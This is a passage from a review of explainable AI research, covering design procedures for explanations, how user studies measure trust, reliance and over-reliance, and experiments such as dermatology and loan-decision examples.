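
A team can use the catalogue to state what it expects users to do with a piece of information and then check whether they do it. Mansi and colleagues imagine doing this for a system that helps welfare workers identify children at risk. The designers might expect a risk score to change workers' decisions about which cases to investigate. If the workers mostly want to discuss the case with someone, the designers could add information about what colleagues decided in similar cases. No welfare workers took part in this exercise.

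Participants most often mentioned trusted outside sources, such as medical databases for doctors and state standards for teachers. Explanation methods such as SHAP don't provide these. But the mock-up's search bar connected to such sources, which may have prompted participants to mention them.

The interviews also showed that participants didn't distinguish between the AI model, its explanations and the rest of the screen, which can make their feedback misleading. If a welfare worker complains that "the AI" doesn't fit her work, the designers may adjust the model when the problem is the layout.

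The catalogue's weak point is its broad definition of action. When asked what they would do with information about the model's variables, one doctor answered "I think I would trust the application more", and Mansi and colleagues count this as a mental action. Their data contain 2,190 mentions of mental actions, 270 of actions outside the system and 200 of actions within it. By this standard, an explanation that makes people trust a faulty system is actionable. A team that uses the catalogue therefore also needs to check whether an explanation leads users to the right action.

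### The same doctor, different explanations

*Beyond Technocratic XAI* (Dhar, Brandl and colleagues, 2025) offers a shorter procedure with three questions: who needs the explanation, what needs explaining, and how to deliver it. A team using it first places the user in one of four groups, based on their goals and their knowledge of the domain and the technology. The team then picks an explanation method by considering, for example, whether the user needs a local or a global explanation and how much computing power is available. Finally, it chooses between numbers, pictures, text and interactive tools. At each stage the team also considers the ethical consequences of its choice.

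Their worked example is close to the hospital case. A model estimates the risk that a patient with heart failure will return to hospital within 30 days, and a clinician must decide whether to intervene. The procedure ends with a bar chart of SHAP values (+0.24 for a recent emergency admission, +0.18 for low sodium and +0.15 for high blood pressure) and a one-sentence summary.

The example was meant to support "actionable interventions", but the longest bar is for a past event, which no intervention can change, much like the emergency visits that the other team removed. The summary also doesn't match the chart, because it gives multiple earlier readmissions as a main reason instead of high blood pressure. According to the procedure's table of methods, SHAP suits developers and auditors best, while counterfactuals suit people like clinicians. Dhar and colleagues describe that table as a starting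 point, not a set of rules, and they expect the presentation to make SHAP accessible. But the case is a thought experiment, so no clinician could report whether the chart helped.

The ethical questions draw attention to the patient, who is most affected by the decision but receives no explanation. The question-driven process could miss the patient, because a team that interviews only doctors and nurses will collect only their questions.

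The procedures could lead to quite different explanations for the same doctor. The question-driven and three-question rows in the table come from worked examples, and the other rows apply each procedure's advice to her case.

| Procedure | What the team focuses on | What the doctor would see |
|---|---|---|
| Wang and colleagues | Biases that could distort her judgement | How common the outcome is among such patients |
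| Question-driven design | Her questions and her reasons for asking | Reasons for the score, risk factors she can change, facts about the data and the level of uncertainty |
| EUCA | The cards she chooses | Perhaps similar patients, if she wants to check the prediction |
| Mansi and colleagues | What she would do next | Clinical guidelines, and what other doctors decided and why |
| Dhar and colleagues | Her limited time and technical knowledge | A bar chart with a short summary |

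These explanations don't contradict one another, so a screen could include several of them. But space and attention are limited, and the procedures would lead a team to prioritise different explanations. A doctor who wants to treat the patient needs to see the risk factors she can change. If she suspects that the score is wrong, similar patients or clinical guidelines may help her more. The frameworks of Mohseni, Langer and Suresh would help the team describe the doctor and her aims, but they don't lead as directly to a particular explanation.

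The procedures are more alike in how they work. None of them gives every user the same explanation, and in all of them the choice of algorithm depends on the user or the purpose. Question-driven design, EUCA and the catalogue also overlap in content. Although researchers developed the three lists in different ways, each includes information about the training data and about what would happen if the inputs changed.

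### Trials by other people

Of these procedures, the question bank has the clearest record of use by people other than its creators. *Identifying Explanation Needs of End-users* (2023) tested it on recordings of 12 art historians using an AI system to search for images. Each thought aloud for about 25 minutes while working on their own research, and nobody prompted them to ask for explanations. Three researchers then matched the historians' comments to the questions in the bank.

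The bank was useful but incomplete. The researchers added 11 questions, including what a button does, which museum a picture comes from and who is responsible for the system. They also had trouble telling some existing questions apart. For example, they often matched the same remark to both "How does the system make predictions?" and "What is the system's overall logic?" They recommend that a team agree on definitions before using the bank.

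By May 2023, Google Scholar listed 434 citations of the original question bank paper, but the researchers found only a few studies that had used the bank to investigate what users need. Kim and colleagues based their survey of 20 bird identification app users on it and added a category for transparency. Another study, by He and colleagues, adapted it for a medical system. The bank seems to work as a first checklist that researchers will extend for each new setting.

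The full question-driven process has had less testing. Besides the hospital project, Liao and colleagues report only one other use, by a team designing a crime analytics system, which had completed only the first half of the process. The system's users set up their own models as well as reading predictions, and they asked questions that didn't fit any of the question bank's categories. Both projects involved the company where the process was developed.

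The art history researchers list the frameworks of Wang, Mohseni, Langer and Suresh among those developed without direct empirical evaluation. This is a little harsh on Wang and colleagues, who worked with clinicians. But even the outside studies of the question bank mainly tested whether it covers the questions people ask, not whether the suggested methods answer them.

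## How is an explanation judged with users?

Researchers can only tell whether one framework leads to better explanations than another if they score the results in the same way. Suppose two teams follow different frameworks to redesign the bank's refusal letter. One reports that applicants rated its letter 4.2 out of 5 for satisfaction. The other reports that applicants who had read its letter could predict the model's decision on a new application 70% of the time. Nobody could tell from these figures which letter is better. Even if both teams reported "trust", their results might not be comparable, since one may measure it with a questionnaire and the other by counting how often people follow the system's advice.

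### Real tasks, simplified tasks and no people

The table applies the three levels of evaluation proposed by Doshi-Velez and Kim to the bank.

| Level | Who takes part | What they do | Example at the bank |
|---|---|---|---|
| Application-grounded | The intended users | The real task, or part of it | Loan officers decide on applications with and without the explanation |
| Human-grounded | Often laypeople | A simplified task | Volunteers read an explanation and predict the model's output |
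| Functionally grounded | Nobody | None; a formula stands in for quality | A program counts the rules in the explanation |

For real tasks, Doshi-Velez and Kim suggest comparing the system's explanations with ones that people have written. In a simplified task, participants might choose the better of two explanations, predict the model's output, or work out what change would produce a different output. FICO's lending contest used the prediction task.

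Tests without people suit early-stage methods, or measures that earlier studies with people have supported. Counting the rules in a list is a sensible test only if someone has shown that people understand shorter lists better. Doshi-Velez and Kim also want the evaluation to match the claim. If a team claims that its explanations help doctors, it should test them with doctors. It doesn't need participants to show that it has found a faster way to produce short rule lists.

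The simpler tests are useful only if they predict what happens in real tasks. Buçinca, Lin and colleagues (2020) tested this in *Proxy Tasks and Subjective Measures Can Be Misleading in Evaluating Explainable AI*, using photographs of 24 plates of food. A simulated AI judged whether fat made up more than a certain share of the nutrients, and was right 75% of the time. It explained its judgements either by listing the ingredients it had recognised or by showing four similar plates.

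In one experiment, participants predicted the AI's answer, and they trusted and preferred the similar plates. In another, participants judged the food themselves with the AI's advice. They trusted and preferred the ingredient lists, but they were better at spotting the AI's errors when they saw the similar plates. Choosing the explanation these users preferred would therefore have left more errors unnoticed. Buçinca and colleagues suggest that the prediction task forces people to study the AI, whereas people making their own decisions can ignore it.

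### Five things to measure

Satisfaction is how pleased people are with an explanation or with the whole system. Researchers usually measure it by asking for ratings. Ratings can't show whether the explanation was true or even informative, because people can be satisfied with one that has hardly any content.

Researchers can measure understanding by asking people whether they understand the system or by testing whether they do. Asking is easier but less reliable, because people tend to overestimate how well they understand things. *A Systematic Review of User-Centred Evaluation of Explainable AI in Healthcare* (Donoso-Guzmán, Sirka Kacafírková and colleagues, 2025) found 33 studies that measured understanding. Seventeen relied only on what users reported, and two used questionnaires to test users' mental models. A test that covers only the explanation can also miss gaps in how well a user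 understands the system. The refused applicant may read "income −20, debts −10" correctly and still not realise that the bank would have refused her even with average debts.

Trust is an attitude, and researchers typically measure it by asking people how much they agree with statements such as "I trust this AI". The answers don't show whether the system deserves that trust. Buçinca and colleagues cite an experiment by Lakkaraju and Bastani in which participants trusted a biased model almost ten times more when given misleading explanations than when given truthful ones that revealed the bias.

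Reliance is what people do with the advice. It is appropriate when they can tell correct advice from incorrect advice and act accordingly, according to the definition that Raees and Papangelis (2026), in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, take from Schemmer and colleagues. Most of the 22 studies they reviewed used two steps: people decide alone, see the AI's advice, and then decide again. Researchers can then calculate two rates:

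- relative AI reliance: how often people switch to the AI's answer when they were wrong and it is right;
- relative self-reliance: how often people keep their own answer when they were right and the AI is wrong.

This requires a known correct answer. A bank often lacks one because it never learns whether a refused applicant would have repaid. The procedure can also change the behaviour it measures. Buçinca and colleagues describe a study by Green and Chen in which people performed best when they had to decide for themselves before seeing the system's recommendation.

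Finally, task performance is how accurately or quickly people work with the system. It is the closest of the five to what most employers want, but it doesn't show whether the explanations helped. People can score well by copying an accurate model's recommendations without reading its explanations. An experiment therefore needs a comparison group that sees only the recommendations.

### More trust, worse decisions

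Suppose a loan officer reviews 100 old applications whose correct outcomes are known. For each one, she decides alone, sees a model's recommendation and decides again. Her initial decisions and the model's recommendations are each correct on 70 applications, but not the same 70. She then repeats the exercise with 100 similar applications, this time with a fluent explanation for every recommendation.

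| First decisions | Applications | Final decision right, no explanation | Final decision right, with explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both right | 50 | 50 | 50 |
| Officer right, model wrong | 20 | 16 | 8 |
| Officer wrong, model right | 20 | 10 | 14 |
| Both wrong | 10 | 0 | 0 |
| Total | 100 | 76 | 72 |

The explanations raise her trust rating from 3 to 4 out of 5, and she ends up agreeing with the model on 86 applications instead of 74. Her relative AI reliance rises from 50% to 70%, so she accepts more good advice. But her relative self-reliance falls from 80% to 40%, and the joint accuracy drops from 76% to 72%. Researchers who measured only trust would conclude that the explanations had succeeded.

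The result also depends on who is working with which model. Suppose a weaker officer judges 60 applications correctly and a better model judges 80 correctly, with 10 that only the officer gets right and 30 that only the model gets right. If this officer changes her mind at the same rates, the same explanations raise joint accuracy from 73% to 75%, so they now look helpful even though their effect on behaviour hasn't changed.

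Researchers don't agree on how to count over-reliance, which means accepting wrong advice. The traditional method counts every wrong recommendation that matches the final decision. In the original example without explanations, it counts 14 out of 30, including the 10 applications where the officer had already made the same mistake. Schemmer and colleagues' method leaves out those 10, because the advice didn't change the officer's decision, and counts 4 out of 20. Raees and Papangelis found ten studies that used the traditional method, ten that used Schemmer and colleagues' method, and two that used another. According to *Measuring and mitigating overreliance to build human-compatible AI* (2025), some researchers report reliance on good and bad advice separately, others combine them into a sum or a ratio, and others look only at joint accuracy.

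### How many papers test with people?

Suh, Hurley and colleagues (2025), in *Fewer Than 1% of Explainable AI Papers Validate Explainability with Humans*, worked with a librarian to search Scopus, a large research database. They found 18,254 papers whose title or abstract mentioned explainable AI or a similar term. Of these, 253 also had a phrase such as "user evaluation" or "human experiment" in the title or abstract, and three people scored each one. They found that 128 reported a test with people, 109 did not, and 16 were off topic. The "fewer than 1%" in the title refers to those 128 papers, which are 0.7% of the 18,254.

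The true share is probably higher. The search matched words such as "human" or "user" followed directly by one of seven terms, including "test", "trial" and "feedback" but not "study". It would therefore have missed an abstract describing "a user study with 40 participants" unless the abstract also contained a listed phrase. It would also have missed papers that mention their participants only in the main text.

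Suh and colleagues reply that even if the figure were ten times too low, only 7% of papers would have tests with people. But they also cite a survey by Nauta and colleagues of about 300 papers from leading AI conferences, about one in five of which evaluated explanations with users. Papers at these conferences may not be typical, so the overall share could be anywhere between these figures, but either way most papers don't include such a test.

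The tests that do exist are often weak. Thirteen of the 128 papers didn't say how many people took part. Many simply asked participants whether they found the output explainable, or had them compare it with an obviously worse explanation, such as one with grammatical errors.

### What the user studies have in common

Aline Mangold and her co-authors looked more closely at 65 user studies in *On the Design and Evaluation of Human-centered Explainable AI Systems*, published in October 2025. They mainly criticise how few researchers use validated questionnaires, which have been tested to check that they measure what they are supposed to. Only 4 of the 28 trust questionnaires were at least partly validated, as were 5 of 18 for understandability and 1 of 15 for satisfaction with the explanation. They also had to exclude some papers because they couldn't work out what the researchers had measured.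 They recommend using existing validated scales and standardising the instructions and interview questions.

Only 26 of the 65 papers asked people whether the explanation itself was useful or satisfying. In the others, people may have liked the system for reasons unrelated to its explanations. The review also defines trust as a form of reliance and counts both attitudes and behaviour as trust. An explanation can affect attitudes and behaviour differently, and combining them can hide that difference.

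The review also extends the design goals that Mohseni and co-authors set for different users. For AI novices, it adds responsible use, acceptance and a good user experience. For data experts, who use machine learning in their work, it adds collaboration with the system and better performance. A test that suits one group may therefore miss what the other needs. The evidence about data experts is thin, since 56 of the studies tested only novices and 4 tested only data experts. The goals also come from what research teams chose to study, and Mangold and her colleagues acknowledge that this may not be what users care about.

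Studies in medicine have similar problems. The healthcare review by Donoso-Guzmán and colleagues covers 82 studies, all of which used a working AI model and computer-generated explanations. About 30 measured trust, 11 satisfaction and only 2 reliance. The reliance count is so low partly because the reviewers define reliance as willingness to hand control to the machine, and put studies of how far doctors changed their decisions in another category.

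The studies had 34.5 participants on average. Of the 41 that were purely quantitative, 21 had 16 participants or fewer, which the reviewers consider too few to draw meaningful conclusions. They advise teams that can't recruit enough doctors to interview a few thoroughly instead. Most teams wrote their own questionnaires, and hardly any reused questions from earlier studies.

Researchers also often leave out basic facts about their participants. *Human-Centered Explainability in Interactive Information Systems* (2025) covers 121 user studies, of which only 34 reported how much the participants knew about AI. Without this information, readers can't tell whether a result applies to novices or experts.

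### A scheme borrowed from recommender systems

Donoso-Guzmán, Ooge and colleagues (2023), in *Towards a Comprehensive Human-Centred Evaluation Framework for Explainable AI*, proposed a common scheme for choosing measures. They adapted Knijnenburg and Willemsen's scheme for recommender systems, which suggest things like films or products. The original links a system's properties to how people perceive it, what they experience and what they then do. The adapted version adds a component for the explanation itself, because an explanation method creates something new whose quality also needs measuring, whereas a recommender selects from things that already exist.

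| Component | Examples of properties |
|---|---|
| System | The model's accuracy; whether similar cases get similar explanations |
| Explanation | Completeness, size, structure |
| Perception | Mental effort; whether the information was expected |
| Experience | Trust, satisfaction, understanding |
| Interaction | Speed, performance, reliance |

The scheme defines 30 properties, lists ways to measure them and maps how they may affect one another. For example, a longer explanation can be more complete, but it may take more effort to read and so be harder to understand. Researchers would measure several properties and estimate all the links together with a statistical method called structural equation modelling. This could help them find out whether an explanation failed and why.

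The researchers use the example of a hospital model that predicts whether a patient will return to the emergency department within 30 days, with SHAP values as the explanation. They choose five outcomes, including trust, understanding and performance, then follow the links back to 12 other properties that may influence them. Estimating a network of 17 properties usually takes hundreds of participants, far more than most of the healthcare studies had. The scheme was also untested in 2023. Some of its links came from earlier research, but others were guesses based on the definitions.

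The healthcare review revised the scheme after comparing it with what researchers had done in practice. The new version adds properties such as people's confidence in their own decisions and the difficulty of the case. It splits understanding into understanding the explanation and understanding the model. It also includes a guide to choosing properties based on the users, the task and the purpose of the AI. A team auditing a model, for instance, should pay more attention to properties of the model.

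"Explanation power" originally meant how well an explanation helps people understand the model's reasons, but the revised definition is how well it gets them to accept the prediction. The loan officer's explanations would score highly under the revised definition, even though they made her decisions worse. Explanation power is worth measuring, but a high score is good only when the prediction is right.

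The reviewers found 85 links between properties in the 82 studies. They counted a link if a quantitative study found a significant correlation or a qualitative study described one property as affecting another. These findings are better evidence than guesses based on definitions, but most of them can't establish that changing one property would change the other.

### A measure for every task?

Some researchers propose supplementing general measures of explanation with ones specific to each field, based on preliminary qualitative studies. *An Overview of the Empirical Evaluation of Explainable AI (XAI)* (2024), which describes this proposal, sorts studies by their aim and finds that 69% tested general ideas about explanation, while only 7% focused on a particular application. The general studies were often methodologically sound but used fictional, simplified tasks without real users. For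 the refused applicant, a field-specific measure might be whether she can pick out the change that would get her a loan, which a general satisfaction score would miss.

The objection is that if every team invents its own measure, results can't be combined into stronger evidence for any method. The overview also cites Kim and colleagues, who call for standard tasks and measures so that researchers can compare different kinds of explanation. *An operational framework for guiding human evaluation in Explainable and Trustworthy AI* instead standardises the procedure for online surveys, from forming a hypothesis to analysing the data. This makes studies easier to repeat, but they measure only how comprehensible people think an explanation is.

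As a possible compromise, Doshi-Velez and Kim imagine a large table with a row for each real task, a column for each explanation method, and a score in each cell for how well the method worked. Researchers could look for tasks on which the same methods do well. For example, the same methods might work well for both preventing medical errors at the bedside and spotting abusive posts on social media, because both involve quick decisions about single cases. Researchers could then use the table to choose which methods to try on a new task.

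The measure in such a table could differ between tasks, as long as everyone working on the same task uses the same one. Filling the table would take a lot of work, because each cell needs an experiment in a real application. When advice has a known right answer, researchers could make results comparable with less work by publishing how often each combination of first decision, advice and final decision occurred. Readers could then calculate joint accuracy and either version of over-reliance themselves.

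## Do explanations help the people who receive them?

A general explanation would have to help people with different knowledge and different tasks. Researchers can test this by giving the same explanations to experts and novices, or several kinds of explanation to similar people, and comparing how well they do.

### Results up to 2024

In 2021, Gagan Bansal and colleagues tested whether explanations help a person and an AI system do better together than either does alone. Their AI was about as accurate as the participants, so people couldn't improve just by copying it. Across three sets of tasks, people working with the AI did better than either people or the AI alone, but explanations didn't add to the gain. The explanations made people more likely to accept the AI's recommendation, whether or not it was correct.

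In the same year, Paleja, Ghuy and colleagues, in *The Utility of Explainable AI in Ad Hoc Human-Machine Teaming*, studied people who work alongside a robot instead of taking its advice. A human player and a computer-controlled robot worked together on a house in the video game Minecraft. The robot gathered materials and made parts, but only the human could build.

In the first experiment, 48 people watched three recordings of about ten minutes. One showed no explanation of the robot's behaviour, one showed a short phrase about what the robot had decided, and one showed the whole decision tree behind the choice, with the active branch highlighted. Every two minutes, the researchers interrupted to ask questions at the three levels of situation awareness that Sanneman and Shah use. Neither explanation helped people perceive what was going on, probably because they could already see both players'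 screens. Both helped people comprehend the robot's decisions, but only the tree helped them predict what the robot would do next.

In the second experiment, 30 people played the game themselves and tried to finish the house as fast as possible. All had played Minecraft for at least 20 hours. Paleja and colleagues later divided them into 17 experts and 13 novices by how fast they had built the house alone. Novices finished significantly faster with the short phrase than with no explanation, but not with the tree. Experts were significantly slower with explanations than without. They also did worse when the robot displayed its guesses about their behaviour as well as the reasons for its own.

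The explanation that gave people the fullest understanding in the first experiment didn't make anyone faster in the second. Paleja and colleagues suspect that reading it took too much attention, and that experts could already predict a cooperative robot well enough. Overall, players still rated the robot with the tree as more intelligent and a better teammate than the robot without explanations. The groups were small, and the researchers set the boundary between them only after collecting the data, so the exact pattern may not hold elsewhere. But the experiment shows that a good situation awareness score doesn't guarantee better work.

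Explanations can also help experts. In *Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances melanoma diagnosis accuracy* (2024), 76 dermatologists diagnosed skin cancer significantly more accurately when the AI explained its predictions than when it gave predictions alone. The size of the gain was unrelated to their experience. This may differ from the Minecraft result partly because a doctor can stop to study a picture, while a player who stops to read loses time.

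### One kind of advice, two audiences

*Explainable AI as a Double-Edged Sword in Dermatology* (Xu, Hu and colleagues, 2025) tested 623 members of the public and 153 primary care doctors on photographs of skin. *Nature Medicine* published the study on 4 August 2026, according to Columbia DBMI's *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient*.

The members of the public each saw 12 photographs and decided whether the mark was a melanoma (a dangerous cancer) or a harmless mole. They judged each photograph with and without an AI that classified ten of the 12 correctly. The researchers randomly gave each person one of four kinds of advice. Some saw only the AI's prediction and its confidence. Others also saw a heat map of the areas that influenced the prediction, similar photographs with the same label, or a written explanation from a language model.

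On average, people were right 69.7% of the time alone and 75.8% with the AI. The table gives the change in accuracy, in percentage points, for each kind of advice.

| What came with the prediction | When the AI was right | When the AI was wrong | All photographs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Confidence only | +8.6 | −14.6 | +4.8 |
| Heat map | +9.5 | −15.3 | +5.5 |
| Similar photographs | +10.9 | −17.0 | +6.3 |
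| Written explanation | +13.4 | −21.1 | +7.7 |

The kinds of advice rank in the same order in every column, so the more a kind of advice helped people when the AI was right, the more it hurt them when the AI was wrong. In each row, the loss is about 1.6 or 1.7 times the gain. An explanation that helped people tell good predictions from bad ones would have raised the gain and reduced the loss. These explanations seem instead to have made people follow the AI more often.

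Whether that is good depends on how often the AI is right. If people kept changing their answers at these rates, an AI would have to be right on a little over 60% of the photographs before any of the four kinds of advice helped. With an AI that was right only half the time, written explanations would lower people's accuracy by almost four points and bare predictions by three. Xu and colleagues' AI was right 83% of the time, so the most persuasive explanations helped most.

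The differences in the last column are not statistically significant, but written explanations caused a significantly larger drop than bare predictions when the AI was wrong. The explanations rarely described features that weren't there. In one case, the AI mistook a harmless mole for a melanoma, and the explanation described the mole's mismatched halves, which are a real warning sign but not proof of cancer. An earlier study, *Fool Me Once?* (2024), also found that written explanations led to over-reliance, though adding heat maps reduced it.

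The doctors had the harder task of naming up to three diseases that could explain each photograph, with help from an AI that was right about 79% of the time. Their first answer was correct 11.5% of the time without the AI and about 33% with it. Predictions without explanations helped them most, adding 25.8 percentage points, and written explanations helped least, adding 17.7. Zewe, in *The benefits of medical AI assistance vary based on user expertise*, reports that clinicians performed best without an explanation. But the difference between those two gains could easily be due to chance (p = 0.27), so the experiment doesn't show that doctors are better off without explanations.

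Xu and colleagues also found that wrong predictions barely affected the doctors' accuracy, and concluded that expertise protects people from bad advice. This may be true, but the doctors had few correct answers that bad advice could change. They seem to have been better at resisting bad advice than at accepting good advice, since their first answer was right far less often than the AI's. The share of photographs with the correct disease among their three answers rose from 16.1% to almost 60%, so they probably often listed the AI's suggestion without putting it first.

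To separate the effect of expertise from that of the task, the researchers gave the doctors' task to 320 medical students. The students relied more on the AI, whether it was right or wrong. More of them were also "deferential", meaning that they never gave a correct answer when the AI was wrong. But a student who would have missed those diseases anyway also counts as deferential, so the measure partly reflects a lack of skill. The same problem affects the study's finding that deferential people had done worse on their own.

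The best evidence that an explanation can work differently for different people comes from how well their confidence tracked their accuracy. With written explanations, more confident doctors tended to be more accurate (a correlation of 0.49, compared with 0.08 without the AI). Among the public, written explanations weakened this link when the AI was wrong. Xu told Zewe that a clinician checks the explanation against a diagnosis she already has in mind, while a layperson may use it to form an opinion.

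Laypeople can sometimes recognise that a prediction is wrong, though. *Investigating the role of AI explanations in lay individuals’ comprehension* (2025) tested explanations on people reading radiology reports. In some cases where the person and the AI were both initially wrong, the person switched to the correct answer after seeing the AI's explanation. An explanation can help in this way if it shows readers something they had overlooked or gives a reason they can recognise as weak.

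### What people ask for

Doctors and patients can also want different explanations of the same diagnosis. *Doctors and Patients Differ in Explanatory Artificial Intelligence* (November 2026) reports that physicians and people standing in for patients both valued explanations of the causes and mechanisms behind a diagnosis, but the stand-ins were significantly more satisfied with counterfactual explanations. Such an explanation might tell a patient which test result would have pointed to a different disease.

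This gives a hospital a reason to offer patients counterfactuals, but it doesn't give patients a reason to believe the diagnosis, because a counterfactual can correctly describe what would have changed the system's diagnosis even if that diagnosis is wrong. To test whether an explanation led to warranted trust, researchers would have to include some wrong diagnoses and see whether people trusted those less.

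People's preferences also depend on what the decision is about. When Ahn and Alikhani compared explanations of several decisions, the most complete ones got the highest ratings overall. But for a journey that would take 20 minutes longer than usual, people rated a comparison with a normal day about as highly as the most complete explanation. Counterfactuals ranked second to last overall for how sufficient and understandable they were, yet they were among the most popular explanations for a refused loan. They may be more useful to a loan applicant, who may be able to raise her income, than to a driver delayed by snow.

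Experts sometimes judge the same explanation more harshly than novices do. In *Explaining AI Without Code*, Abarca, Carvallo and colleagues (2026) asked ten machine learning experts and ten novices to use three explanation methods, including a version of SHAP, in software that requires no programming. Most participants completed the tasks. Novices tended to rate the explanations more highly, while experts were more likely to find them incomplete or lacking in detail. With only 20 participants, the difference in ratings was not statistically significant at the usual threshold (p = 0.08). The study measured opinions rather than decisions, so the explanations may have helped the experts just as much despite their lower ratings.

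Interviews suggest that the need for explanations varies even within one profession. In *The Role of Explanations in AI-Generated Alerts*, a senior nurse said that junior staff need explanations more than senior staff do. Another nurse saw less need for a complex explanation when software assigns a patient to a bed than when it helps diagnose pneumonia. If the medical students in Xu and colleagues' experiment are typical of junior staff, the people who most need an explanation may also be the least able to notice when it is wrong.

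Mingels and Penders (2026), in *Investigating Context in How Clinicians Make Sense of AI*, reanalysed interviews with eight clinicians and eight AI experts in the Netherlands. The AI experts emphasised technical characteristics and performance measures. The clinicians wanted to know how to act on the system's output in their own work, and their needs varied with their role and clinical setting. The clinicians also left much of the judgement about whether to trust a system to institutions. A doctor who uses a system because her hospital has approved it may not look to its explanations for a reason to trust it.

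### Trusting an unfavourable ruling

People usually can't overrule a decision made about them, but they may be able to appeal. UCD Smurfit School's *People trust unfavourable AI-assisted court decisions* (2026) reports an experiment in which 859 UK adults imagined that a court had ruled against them with the help of AI. One group got an explanation of how the AI worked, another learned how it had reached its recommendation, and a third got no explanation.

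All the ratings used a seven-point scale. With an explanation, people's confidence that the process was reliable rose from 2.82 to 4.22, and their emotional trust in it rose from 2.72 to 3.60. Their intention to appeal fell from 5.26 to 4.46 when the explanation covered how the AI worked, and to 4.33 when it covered how the AI reached its recommendation. The changes are sizeable, but people with an explanation still leaned towards appealing.

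The reported results don't separate sound rulings from unsound ones, so they can't show whether the extra trust was warranted. Suppose the researchers had put a mistake in half of the rulings, such as a payment the AI had overlooked. A good explanation would make people less likely to appeal against the sound rulings and more likely to appeal against the mistaken ones. An explanation that reduced both kinds of appeal equally would leave more mistakes uncorrected.

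In the experiment, a feeling of respect was the strongest link between explanations and trust, accounting for 61 to 72% of the relationship. Marius Claudy, one of the researchers, says that an explanation signals that the court respects people's need to understand. One worry is that a court could send that signal with an explanation that contains very little, since people can be satisfied with such explanations. The two explanations tested also had similar effects, even though only one was about how the AI had reached its recommendation.

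Courts have good reasons to show respect whether or not it affects appeals. But in the Austrian credit case, the Court of Justice of the EU required an explanation that would let the customer challenge the decision. By that standard, fewer appeals aren't a success in themselves.

### Evidence instead of a recommendation

Most of these systems gave people an answer and then explained it. Miller (2023), in *Explainable AI Is Dead, Long Live Explainable AI!*, argues that this is the wrong order for many important decisions. He imagines two friends with good judgement. Bluster always tells you what to do and why, even when unsure. Prudence asks what you are thinking of doing, then gives you the evidence for and against it. Miller thinks explainable AI has mostly produced systems that behave like Bluster. When he asked the audience at a talk which friend they would prefer, only three of more than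 100 people chose Bluster.

One of Miller's two main arguments is that explanations haven't solved the problem they were meant to solve, which is that people ignore good recommendations and follow bad ones. He cites a series of experiments in which explanations did little to change this, along with a few in which they helped. When explanations fail, a common reason is that people pay little attention to them. Miller and his colleagues saw this with expert board game players who used an AI assistant. Many didn't really engage with its recommendations or its explanations.

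The other argument is about how people make decisions. A doctor who sees an unusual mark on a patient's skin thinks of diseases that could have caused it, then looks for evidence that supports or rules out each one. Philosophers call this abductive reasoning. If a system tells her "melanoma" and explains how it got there, she also has to understand why it gave that answer. The explanation helps with that, but she still has to work out what caused the mark.

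Contrastive explanation, which Miller had spent years promoting, doesn't avoid this. If the doctor asks why the system chose melanoma rather than another cancer, the explanation will give her the reasons for melanoma but not the reasons for the other cancer, which might be the right answer. Miller still thinks good explanations are contrastive and selective, but he wants people to be able to compare any two options, including two the system rates as less likely.

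He calls his alternative evaluative AI, or hypothesis-driven decision support. The person chooses a hypothesis, and the system presents the evidence for and against it. He draws partly on Rudolph's 2003 study of trainee anaesthetists. Trainees who fixed on their first idea did poorly, and those who kept an open mind about everything did little better. Those who quickly settled on an idea and then looked for evidence against it made the best decisions.

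Miller sketches a screen for diagnosing skin lesions. The system narrows seven possible diagnoses to three without indicating which is most likely. When the doctor selects basal cell carcinoma, a common skin cancer, the screen lists the evidence for it (the lesion's position on the back, its colour, some scarring and occasional bleeding) and the evidence against it (the asymmetric shape, itching and a recent change of colour). The doctor can then do the same for melanoma, and she makes the final decision.

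One way to produce such a list, which Miller mentions, is to calculate a "weight of evidence" for each finding:

weight = log₂ [ P(finding | disease) / P(finding | no disease) ]

In a fictional example, 40% of basal cell carcinomas bleed, compared with 10% of other lesions. Bleeding is four times as common with the disease, which gives it a weight of +2. If 10% of basal cell carcinomas itch, compared with 20% of other lesions, itching has a weight of −1. The sum is +1, so the two findings together double the odds of the disease, as long as bleeding doesn't make itching more or less likely within either group of lesions. Feature attributions can also be positive or negative, but they usually explain the answer the system has already chosen, whereas here the doctor chooses which disease to test.

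Miller proposes this only for decisions that are important and fairly rare, where a person is accountable and has time to think. He accepts that recommendations may work better when an organisation must make many decisions. Regulators and scientists would still need the older kinds of explanation.

### Would people do better with Prudence?

A smaller change is to make people think for themselves before they see the AI's recommendation. Miller describes 2021 experiments in which Buçinca and colleagues tested three ways of doing this. The methods reduced over-reliance slightly but had no significant effect on performance, and participants liked them least. Miller objects that the AI still acts like Bluster, his imagined adviser who recommends a decision and justifies it, except that the recommendation comes later.

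Xu and colleagues also varied when participants saw the AI's advice. Half judged each photograph alone and then saw the advice, while the others saw the advice first and later reconsidered without it. Final accuracy was about the same either way, among both doctors and the public. But people who saw the advice first did worse when it was wrong, and among doctors given written explanations, the share who were deferential was 19 points higher when the advice came first. Xu and colleagues call this clear evidence for letting people decide first. It supports doing so where the AI's mistakes are especially serious, but it doesn't show that people will make fewer mistakes overall. The AI gave a recommendation in both orders, so the experiment doesn't test Miller's proposal.

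Miller himself raises the objection that people who ignore explanations may ignore evidence too. He answers that people will be more willing to use a tool that keeps them in control and follows the way they already think. That is plausible for a specialist with a difficult case. As Miller points out, most of the experiments in which people paid little attention used ordinary volunteers with little at stake, so they may not predict what specialists would do.

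Miller concedes that using evaluative AI would also take more effort than reading a recommendation. A loan officer with 40 applications may not have time to weigh the evidence on each. She could reserve the process for borderline cases, but if the bank's model decides which cases are borderline, it has already influenced her.

Choosing which options to show raises a similar problem. If the system reduces seven diagnoses to three and drops the right one, the doctor may never consider it. In an experiment reported by LMU München's *Medizinische Diagnosen*, radiologists were more likely to follow the AI's mistakes when they saw a list of possible diagnoses. The researchers suggest that a list can seem to cover every possibility. Miller's screen would at least show evidence against each option. Another solution, which Zewe reports from the dermatology study, is for the user to name a diagnosis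 first and the AI to add others.

Even if the doctor decides which diagnoses to consider, the system supplies the evidence. A model that mistakes a mole for a melanoma may also exaggerate the evidence for melanoma. If the screen shows numerical weights, she can add them up for each disease and pick the highest total, which turns the evidence back into a recommendation.

The approach also depends on people having good ideas to test. Experts often do, but a layperson looking at a mole may have no hypothesis except that it's probably fine. Columbia DBMI reports a more modest aim for patients. The AI would help them prepare for an appointment by identifying what they have noticed and learned, what is still uncertain, and what they want to ask. The doctor would then make the diagnosis with them.

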